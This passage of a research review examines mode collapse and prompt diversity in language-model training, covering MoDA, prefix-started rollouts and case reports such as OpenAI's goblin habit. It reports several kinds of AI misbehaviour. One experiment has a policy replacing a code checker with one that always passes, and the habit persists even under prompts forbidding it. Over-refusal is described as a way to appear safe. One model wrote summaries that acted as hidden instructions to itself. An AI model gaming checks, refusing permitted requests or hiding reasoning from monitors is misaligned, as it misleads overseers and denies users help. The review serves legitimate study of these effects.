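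The training set had 10,000 prompts, four-fifths of them general instructions from Tülu 3 and the rest open-ended requests from a collection called Infinite-Chat. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. It includes DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization*, which trains the model to prefer rare good responses to common poor ones. Variety is the average embedding distance between responses, and the quality scores are comparable only within a row:

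| Test | Variety: original | Variety: DivPO | Variety: MoDA | Quality: original | Quality: MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat, new prompts | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 | not scored | not scored |
| NoveltyBench, creative requests | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench, scientific hypotheses | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience, ideas for new papers | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

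MoDA greatly increased variety on three of the four tests, including HypoBench, which was unlike most of the training data. On PreScience, variety changed little and quality fell slightly. For Infinite-Chat, the paper reports accuracy on seven general ability tests instead of a direct quality score. That accuracy rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent without role labels, so training did not seem to harm the model's ordinary answers.

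When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18. When the researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Some variety of this kind may come from changing a word in a familiar pattern, and at least a few of these books are doubtful answers.

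With reasoning turned on, the average distance on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909, close to the score for unrelated texts, which is suspicious for responses to the same request. On NoveltyBench, the distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800 while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so the quality threshold did not always prevent the policy from giving less useful responses to increase the distance between them.

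Several ablations help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the reward. With role labels but no further training, the original model produced much less variety than MoDA, whose embedding distance was 77 per cent higher. Training with the labels and only the quality reward produced even less variety than using the labels without training. This result is the most relevant to ordinary RLHF, because it suggests that adding arbitrary labels to prompts won't prevent collapse if the reward doesn't favour variety.

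With only the diversity reward, the model produced the most varied responses, but its accuracy collapsed when the role labels were present. With the full reward but a single role for all six responses, variety rose slightly over the original model, but less than with six roles. Different labels helped, probably because the policy can learn a separate response for each one instead of randomising under a single prompt. Handwritten personas, such as a creative problem solver, did worse than plain numbers.

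The variety from MoDA depends on giving the model different labels when people use it. A user who sends the same request twice without a label may still get two similar stories. The developer of a service that shows several suggestions at once can easily supply different labels by generating each suggestion under a different role.

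## Experiments that start the rollout partway through a response

A developer can also supply a prefix, the start of a response. The policy then learns to continue partial responses it would seldom write itself, such as the first two-thirds of a correct proof. The reward should change only how the policy continues the response.

### What a prefix exposes to the reward

Suppose a developer tries three prefixes with the lighthouse prompt:

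- A good prefix is the first half of a story that readers loved, about a keeper's daughter who rows out to relight the lamp. The reward compares ways to finish a story that the policy would rarely have begun.
- A flawed prefix is three paragraphs about waves and gulls, with no characters. Some continuations start a plot and others add more waves. An accurate reward model would teach the policy to recover. One that overrates descriptions of the sea would teach it to keep padding.
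- A random prefix is the opening of a pancake recipe. The reward compares ways of getting back to the lighthouse, a skill that the policy will hardly ever need.

Varied prefixes might also slow mode collapse, because a policy that always opens its stories with Elias would get some training on ghost stories. But training the policy to continue a ghost story doesn't directly make it more likely to begin one.

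*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) started rollouts partway through human-written summaries. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started them from faulty reasoning about safety. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *POPE* both used RLVR and gave the model partial solutions to hard mathematics problems.

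| Experiment | Source of prefixes | Rollouts with a prefix | Main baseline | Evidence on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Human summaries | All, or 25 to 75% in further tests | PPO | None |
| Peng and colleagues | Other models' faulty reasoning | Half of those on safety prompts | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | None |
| *POPE* | Human solutions | Half | GRPO | Entropy and pass@k |
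| Setlur and colleagues | The starting model's own correct solutions | Three-quarters | Reinforcement learning, with or without SFT first | Entropy and pass@k |

All four experiments left the prefix tokens out of the reinforcement learning update. None of them counted exploitative responses, and only Chang and colleagues reported both a reward model's score and a separate judgement of quality.

### Restarting from human summaries

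Chang and colleagues tested prefixes in ordinary RLHF with a method they call DR-PO. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and then used PPO with a KL penalty. Each rollout started from a human summary cut off at a random point, and the policy wrote the rest.

At test time, the policy wrote whole summaries. GPT-4 preferred them to the human summaries 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for PPO and 52.6 per cent for DPO. The average reward-model score was 1.52 for DR-PO and 1.17 for PPO, although the two policies had moved about equally far from the reference model. Since the GPT-4 win rate rose along with the score, there is little sign that prefixes increased exploitation, though GPT-4 may share some of the reward model's biases.

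They also varied the share of rollouts that started from a prefix, with one run for each setting:

| Rollouts with a prefix | Win rate against human summaries | Reward-model score | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.08 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.77 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.63 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.32 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.65 |

Win rates varied by about two points across the three runs of each method in the main comparison, so the small differences in this table mean little. Results still generally improved with more prefixes. At 75 per cent, the policy scored higher than PPO while staying closer to the reference model, so the higher score did not depend on greater drift.

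DR-PO also did better than PPO on news articles, which the policies had not been trained on. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to the reference ones 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for PPO. In a separate dialogue test, DR-PO beat PPO at all three model sizes, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Chang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, DR-PO can do at least as well on the true reward as any policy whose responses the dataset covers. Coverage here is the same idea as in the classical results on starting states. In the proof, they assume that the restart points come from the SFT model's own responses, but in the experiment they took them from human summaries.

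### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues began by showing how strongly an opening can steer a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. A 32-billion-parameter model responded safely to 72 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 35 per cent when it had to continue from 200 words of reasoning by a much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's safety score rose from 14 to 51 per cent when it continued from the larger model's reasoning.

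A safe model can become less safe when it continues from the reasoning of a slightly less safe one. Qwen3-4B scored 95 per cent by itself and 84 per cent when it continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

The RECAP training method deliberately starts the policy's responses with bad reasoning. Harmful requests come with a prefix that leans towards helping, and harmless ones with a prefix that leans towards refusing. The policy has to abandon the supplied reasoning to earn a high reward. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The prefixes were 500 words long, and the mathematics problems never had them.

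The table compares RECAP with DAPO on the same prompts, for a policy with 8 billion parameters. The safety scores come from a language-model judge, and higher is better in every row:

| Test | Original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safety on disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
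| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The gain on disguised requests is good evidence of transfer, because that test gave the model no reasoning to start from. Early in training, DAPO was ahead on these requests, but RECAP overtook it.

The drop in helpfulness under DAPO looks like a mild form of reward exploitation, since a policy can appear safe by refusing too much. RECAP avoided the drop, probably because it also trained the policy to override reasoning that led to needless refusals. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, both methods scored 96.8 for helpfulness.

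In further tests on the safety prompts alone, Peng and colleagues found that safety rose, then fell, as they increased the share of harmful requests with prefixes. When every harmful request had one, the policy did not learn to begin safe reasoning on its own. Prefixes of 700 words also did worse than 500-word ones.

Safe prefixes gave clearly worse results than no prefixes. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policy could earn a high reward by following the safe reasoning, so it never learned to correct unsafe reasoning. Good prefixes aren't always harmful, but the policy learns little from a prefix if nearly every continuation from it succeeds.

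Peng and colleagues did not measure diversity. They read some responses and thought RECAP's reasoning covered more aspects of a request. They suggest that recovering from flawed openings encourages the policy to explore more paths.

RECAP takes flawed reasoning from other models. *Self-ReSET* (2026) instead saves the policy's own unsafe reasoning and starts new rollouts from it, so the errors are ones the policy actually makes. It never saves rollouts that began from a saved error, because errors could otherwise build up from one round to the next.

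Starting from wrong openings can also restore the learning signal from problems that the policy nearly always solves. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts rollouts from prefixes of the policy's rare failed attempts. One version picks prefixes from which the policy succeeds about half the time. The paper reports that models trained this way recover better from misleading openings, based on a test that used 131 mathematics questions and supplied between 10 and 90 per cent of an incorrect response.

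### Partial solutions to hard problems

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It solves the problem once in about 1,250 attempts, so a group of eight rollouts has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a correct answer. If the developer supplies the first 12 steps, the policy succeeds about 6 per cent of the time, and the group's chance of containing a correct answer rises to 38 per cent.

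On real problems, accuracy rises less regularly as the prefix gets longer. Setlur and colleagues found that it stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key idea, then jumped. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) therefore adjusts the prefix for each problem during training, aiming for a success rate of about 50 per cent. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) measures the rest of a solution by how surprising the text is, rather than by its length.

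*POPE* uses short prefixes of human solutions. The researchers chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they found the shortest prefix that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prefix appears in the prompt, with an instruction to continue from it, so the policy can revisit earlier steps.

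The table gives results without any supplied solution. The figures for hard problems are for the training problems themselves, while HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition:

| Training set | Hard, one attempt (%) | Hard, pass@16 (%) | HMMT, one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems and partial solutions | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
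| The same, with partial solutions | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Prefixes helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems, so they can reduce the harm from an unbalanced prompt set.

The human solutions were much less useful as examples to imitate. After SFT on the full solutions, the model solved only 2.0 per cent of the hard problems in one attempt.

Setlur and colleagues used longer prefixes and did not need human solutions. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for reasoning had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling from the model until it solved each one. They cut each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 per cent of its length and trained on the three prefixes and the original problem.

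With the same total computation, including that used to find the solutions, this method beat the best baseline by 45 percentage points on the training problems without prefixes, and by 30 points with Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME, the Llama model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent.

Setlur and colleagues take the method's higher pass@k as a sign of greater diversity. On the AIME, the gain was 18 points at eight attempts and 28 points at 64. This is evidence against a severe collapse, but greater ability also raises pass@k, and Setlur and colleagues did not count the different correct solutions to each problem.

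Token entropy fell as low as 0.01 when reinforcement learning followed SFT on the same correct solutions, while training with prefixes preserved most of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not cause such a large drop either, so the result shows an advantage over starting with SFT on the solutions, but not over ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Transfer to prompts without a prefix

Most of these experiments also trained on some ordinary prompts, which could account for part of the improvement on problems without prefixes. Setlur and colleagues ruled this out by training only on problems with prefixes. Accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. When they trained only on very long prefixes, transfer took longer but was still measurable after 800 steps.

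Their theory shows that adding prefixed problems leaves the best policy for the original problems unchanged, provided that each prefix comes from a correct solution and a single policy could reproduce all those solutions. This doesn't explain the transfer, because it doesn't imply that training only on the later steps will improve the earlier ones. For that improvement, the policy must share parameters between the earlier and later steps, as in the example where a habit spread from lighthouse stories to stories about a baker.

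The content of the prefix also matters. In another test, Setlur and colleagues put a different problem and its full solution before the target problem, which the policy had to solve. When the two problems called for the same strategy, training raised pass@4 to 63 per cent on the target problem and to 60 per cent on the prefix problem, which the policy was never asked to solve during training. Training on the target problem alone raised its pass@4 to only 18 per cent. Putting an unrelated problem in the prefix gave about the same result as ordinary training, so a random prefix may do little harm but doesn't seem to help.

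*POPE* tested whether transfer happens because policies often restate or revise the supplied steps, and so practise parts of the solution that they will later have to write themselves. It changed the instruction to forbid repeating or mentioning the partial solution. The policy then solved more problems with a prefix but did worse without one. A developer who tracked only the reward on prefixed rollouts would therefore have chosen the instruction that gave worse results without a prefix.

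Starting every rollout from a prefix worked best for Chang and colleagues but reduced safety for Peng and colleagues. One likely reason is that Chang and colleagues cut summaries at random points, some near the beginning, so the policy practised almost every part of the task. In Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, the policy always took over after a long passage of bad reasoning, so it never practised starting a response well. Mixing in ordinary prompts, or cutting some prefixes very short, should reduce the policy's dependence on the prefix.

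Another option is to shorten the prefix gradually, as R³ does. *MOER* (2026) does this with an expert's reasoning. The gap in accuracy between rollouts with and without prefixes closes over training, and *MOER* takes this as a sign that the policy has absorbed the expert's ability. But the gap would shrink anyway as the prefixes became shorter, so a better test would measure it on a fixed set of prefixes throughout training.

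*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures dependence on a hint more directly, by comparing a correct response's probability with and without the hint. If the two probabilities are similar, the policy could have written the response without the hint. The paper proves that lower reliance on hints gives a stronger guarantee of transfer to prompts without them. The same comparison should work for prefixes.

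### Imitation and misplaced credit

Training on supplied openings could teach a policy to write like their source, even if the update skips the prefix tokens. Continuations that match the opening's style may score better, and the policy could then use that style on ordinary prompts too. If the prefixes for the lighthouse prompt all came from one author, the policy might stop collapsing onto Elias and collapse onto that author's voice instead.

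Some evidence counts against simple copying. DR-PO's summaries shared no more words with the human references than PPO's did; both had overlap scores of 33.7. Setlur and colleagues also tracked which methods a policy used on one hard problem. At the start of training, about 90 per cent of its responses to prefixed versions of the problem relied on the Erdős–Gallai theorem, because more than half the prefixes mentioned that theorem. That share fell steadily, while the share using Dirichlet's theorem grew from below 2 per cent. The same shift appeared in responses without a prefix.

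This shows that the reward can overcome a suggestion in the prefix, but the evidence comes from a single problem where a program checked the answers. In *POPE*, an example solution written without guidance still reused several ideas from the human solution. Reusing ideas is useful for a hard problem, but it could reduce variety in fiction, where no check on the answer would push the policy away from the source's style. None of the four experiments measured how varied the policy's openings were before and after training.

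Prefixes can also cause the policy to get credit for tokens it did not write. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) points out that, without masking, the prefix tokens receive the reward for the continuation that the policy writes after them. Masking sets the prefix tokens' contribution to the update to zero.

Masking the supplied opening does not always stop GRPO from reinforcing a continuation because of the opening's quality. Suppose GRPO compares four lighthouse stories in one group, two with an excellent supplied opening and two without. The first two score 7 and the others score 3, so the adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without masking, the update makes the supplied opening more probable. With masking, the update still reinforces both continuations, even if they are dull and all the extra reward came from the opening. If GRPO compares only stories with the same opening, the two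 stories that scored 7 both get an adjusted score of 0, so neither continuation is reinforced.

A long, excellent prefix may cause problems even in such a group. If the prefix largely determines the reward model's score, different endings will get similar scores, and GRPO will magnify differences that may be mostly noise. These experiments did not test for this.

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives the model between 20 and 100 per cent of a reference solution. At 100 per cent, the model's task is to verify the solution instead of completing it, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model could have solved the problem.

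Sometimes a developer may want the policy to learn the opening too. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) trained models on multi-step tasks, starting from the first part of a teacher's successful attempt. In one environment, the average success rate was 52.6 per cent when the teacher's actions served only as context and 70.3 per cent when the model was also trained on them. The share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 80.0 to 94.5 per cent. Imitating the teacher helped because its early actions led to states where the policy could succeed. For an open-ended request, the same method would train the policy to begin as the teacher does, so the variety of its openings would depend on the variety of the teacher's.

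## Case reports from trained and deployed models

Some of the best-known examples of mode collapse come from models that were not trained to study the effect of prompts. These examples show how far a repeated behavior can spread in practice, but the companies behind the models usually changed several things at once and published few details, so it is hard to tell how much the prompts contributed.

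### The wedding-party policy

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, retells an early anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. While he was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a policy too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. According to the post, the policy then ended every completion with a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

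According to Christiano, the reward model scored the sentiment of the completion, regardless of how the story began. It measured sentiment poorly, and he thinks it was probably much more confident that weddings were positive than that other happy events were, so a wedding was the highest-scoring way to continue any story.

This means r(x, y) in the formula for the optimal policy does not depend on the prompt x. The prompt then affects the optimal policy only through the reference model, and a weak KL penalty removes most of that influence. Suppose all endings score the same except a wedding, which scores 1 point more. The reference model ends 1 in 20 romances with a wedding, but only 1 in 1,000 ghost stories. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy ends 28 per cent of romances and 0.7 per cent of ghost stories with a wedding. With β = 0.1, it does so for 99.9 per cent of romances and 96 per cent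 of ghost stories.

Adding more kinds of fiction to the training set would not have helped, because a wedding ending would have scored highest on those prompts too. Varied prompts can't prevent collapse when the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. They can help only if the reward model also scores how well the ending suits the story.

This account is a second-hand recollection without published data. As far as Christiano knows, OpenAI didn't investigate the policy further. His team tested it only on fiction prompts, so nobody knows whether it would have written about weddings in response to other kinds of prompts.

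Conjecture reproduces samples from another OpenAI policy, a summariser that had been optimised too far for its reward model's score. It wrote nearly every summary in the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees", and one sample ended "pls halp". The summaries still described the posts they were based on, so only their style had collapsed. If a reward model overrates one style on every prompt, a policy can collapse onto that style even when the reward takes the prompt into account.

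### Different fixed answers to different prompts

Most of Conjecture's post is about text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to developers. When asked "Are bugs real?", it almost always replied that there was no single answer, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99 per cent. The older davinci model, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, gave much more varied replies.

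When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly. Small changes in wording usually left the most likely number the same, but a completely different prompt often changed it. That number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10 to 70 per cent. When the prompt asked the model to imitate a Python interpreter, its answers were spread much more evenly.

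Answers from text-davinci-002 varied little on any one prompt but still differed between prompts, while the wedding-party policy gave every prompt the same ending. Christiano attributes this difference to the training goal, since OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to address the user's request, and different requests have different best answers. Conjecture suggested instead that a policy may first learn separate fixed outputs, which merge into one as training continues. Testing this would require checkpoints from throughout a training run, which neither case provides.

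Christiano also pointed out that a fixed answer can be what the developer wants. A model that is 80 per cent sure of a claim should answer "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five. But this doesn't explain why a model would pick 97 more often than other numbers when asked for a random one.

The fixed answers were also hard to change partway through. Conjecture edited the reply about bugs and had the model continue from the edit, choosing the most likely token each time. A few edits led to a different conclusion, but after one claiming that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the reply still ended with exactly the same sentence. This suggests a limit to training with prefixes. If the policy always returns to its usual ending after an unusual opening, the reward has no unusual endings to reinforce.

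Questions and instructions, which were probably common in the training data, were especially likely to produce fixed answers. But when text-davinci-002 completed a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, written in the style of an anonymous web forum, the narrator left at the end of nearly every version. Few training prompts can have looked like this, so the collapse was not limited to familiar formats.

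### The correction about text-davinci-002

The post was written on the assumption that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Several credible sources later indicated that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. The observations are still evidence of collapse, but probably not of collapse caused by RLHF.

Conjecture's follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, with text-davinci-002 and the base model for both, code-davinci-002. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. On four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the two trained models' entropy. The post concludes that RLHF does not appear to cause more collapse than supervised fine-tuning.

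When the older davinci model was given the lawyer story, somebody left in six of the first ten completions, so that ending was not a clear sign of fine-tuning. But the sampling temperature was only 0.3, which makes any model repeat its most likely answers.

The entropy comparison covers only a few prompts and a single choice of number on each. The writer Gwern objected that token entropy would miss the wedding-party collapse, since a story can reach the same wedding by many equally likely routes. In his own use, text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002. The post's author replied that he had tried comparing embeddings of whole completions but gave up because the embeddings placed similar texts far apart.

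In a controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues found that a model's summaries were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT. This is better evidence on this point than OpenAI's models provide, because those models differed in their data as well as their training method, and OpenAI did not publish the training prompts.

### The goblin habit

The most detailed case report about a training prompt is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes users who had received phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

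OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few creatures in its replies asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

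A second investigation found that many of the mentions came in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it.

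OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with either word, and did so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from training on the Nerdy personality.

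It also describes how the habit can grow from one round of training to the next. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the policy writes more of them. OpenAI then uses some of the model's responses as SFT data, which makes later models more likely to mention goblins. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

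OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

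The habit was a mild form of both reward exploitation and mode collapse. Creature metaphors earned extra reward whether or not they improved the answer, and the same few words appeared in answers on unrelated subjects. But OpenAI published no measure of diversity, and some people who chose Nerdy may have liked the goblin metaphors. OpenAI also didn't explain how it computed the Nerdy reward, which may not have come from a model trained on human preferences.

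### How far the goblin evidence goes

Measurements made during training, with and without the prompt, are much better evidence of transfer than the mentions in ChatGPT alone, because people who choose a nerdy personality may ask different questions and the prompt itself encourages whimsical language. The training measurements show that the habit also grew where the Nerdy reward did not apply.

The nearly equal growth also suggests that almost all the change was shared across prompts, so training hardly tied the habit to the Nerdy prompt. In the earlier example with shared parameters, by contrast, training on lighthouse stories raised the log-odds of a habit only half as much on stories about a baker. For a rare habit, a fourfold rise on the lighthouse prompt would then come with a twofold rise on the baker prompt.

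If so, this stage of training did not create the 78-fold gap either, because the ratio between two rates stays the same when both grow by the same factor. The gap would have to come from the wording of the prompt, earlier training, or differences between users.

However, the same proportional increase can mean very different absolute increases. If goblins appeared in 1 per cent of responses with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01 per cent of those without it, and both rates tripled, the rises would be 2 and 0.02 percentage points respectively. OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates, so it is unclear how often an ordinary user would have noticed the transfer.

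The account is also the company's own report on its own models. OpenAI does not describe retraining a model without the Nerdy prompts, or with those prompts but without the reward. Several explanations therefore remain possible:

- Reinforcement learning on the Nerdy prompt changed parameters that also affect ordinary responses, as OpenAI believes.
- SFT on earlier responses spread the habit. This could explain growth between models, but not growth within a single reinforcement learning run.
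- Another reward slightly favoured creature metaphors on ordinary prompts. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward stood out, but not what the other rewards did.
- The models already had the habit, and more training of any kind made it stronger. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have begun before GPT-5.1.

More than one of these could be true. The audit also doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same responses and scoring them again. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so fewer goblins in a later model wouldn't show which change had worked.

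Controlled experiments make transfer more plausible. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations improved behaviour in other subjects. By contrast, the behaviour of policies that learned to exploit only gullible users continued to depend on a cue. One difference is that harmful answers to other users lost reward, whereas OpenAI mentions no penalty for goblins on ordinary prompts.

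### Recreating the habit in small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit with SFT. They took requests from Tülu 3's training data and generated answers that all mentioned goblins. They then fine-tuned small open models on these answers under different system prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

With that line as the training prompt, the habit stayed mostly where they had trained it. The model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often with the line than with other system prompts. This seems to contradict OpenAI's account, but the result changed when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins, averaged over three system prompts used for training:

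| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | With the training prompt (%) | With other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With a system prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without one, then with one | 72.8 | 68.0 |

(For models trained only without a system prompt, the middle column uses the same three prompts as the other rows.)

After the initial training, fine-tuning under a system prompt raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. The same fine-tuning had almost no effect under other prompts when the model started without the habit. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the character a model adopts without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. In their account, a habit spreads to other prompts if training changes this shared persona, but not if it changes only a more specific one.

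In a study of 120 fine-tuned models covering four behaviours, researchers measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activations before training, compared with having no system prompt. The larger the change, the more the behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Reusing SFT data may therefore have contributed to the goblin case. If the SFT data had already made mentioning goblins part of the default persona, later training on the Nerdy prompt could have spread the habit further. But every answer in the recreation mentioned a goblin, while OpenAI's reward only favoured creatures when they happened to appear. A habit learned through SFT on fixed answers may also spread differently from one learned through reinforcement learning.

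Zhao and colleagues ran one test with reinforcement learning, using coding problems instead of goblins. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and let the policy replace the checker with one that always passed. Every training prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. After training, the policy exploited the checker in 49.8 per cent of responses with that prompt, 41.8 per cent without a system prompt, and 53.6 per cent with a prompt that forbade it. The exploitation thus spread almost completely beyond the training prompt. However, programming may be close to the model's default role, so a playful persona might have given a different result.

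Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result from MacDiarmid and others (2025) at Anthropic, who found that exploitation a model learned under one system prompt continued even under prompts that explicitly prohibited it.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop the spread by adding a KL penalty on responses without the training system prompt. In the coding experiment, this penalty reduced exploitation to at most 0.2 per cent under all four test prompts. Accuracy with the programmer prompt was 44.2 per cent, compared with 45.4 under ordinary GRPO and 38.0 before training. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight eliminated exploitation, but accuracy reached only 40.7 per cent. These accuracy differences are uncertain because results varied by several points between runs.

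The additional penalty also worked for goblins. In Qwen3-4B, after SFT with "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt, the penalty cut the share of responses mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent. The model still mentioned goblins in 61.0 per cent of responses under the training prompt. A developer could use this method to confine a personality's habits to that personality without knowing in advance what those habits will be.

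### Chance and detection

Training runs that use the same prompts may still produce policies with different habits. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO 60 times, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In some runs the policy claimed to have feelings, in another it wrote hyphenated nonsense, and in one it praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

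Half the runs used different wording to ask for the reward, but results also varied widely among runs with the same wording. This was a toy project, and a model that rates itself has a much less stable target than one trained on human preferences. Still, the variation suggests that the choice of goblins over some other playful word may have been partly luck. If so, retraining once without the Nerdy prompts would not be enough to test OpenAI's explanation, because the habit could disappear or change by chance.

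An online essay, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this habit only because it appeared as a single searchable word. It suggests that less visible habits, such as a preference for certain formatting or ways of framing an answer, spread between prompts more often. The essay offers no data on how common such habits are, but token counts would miss many of them.

OpenAI has since begun to publish more reports of unexpected behaviour. In September 2026 it introduced a framework for releasing them soon after observing a problem, even if it hasn't explained or fixed the cause. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six cases. In one, an unreleased model summarised its progress on long tasks and, in 27 instances during training, wrote summaries that acted as hidden instructions to itself. Other developers can learn from early reports like these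 what to look for, but linking a behaviour to particular training prompts would still require the kind of audit OpenAI carried out for goblins.
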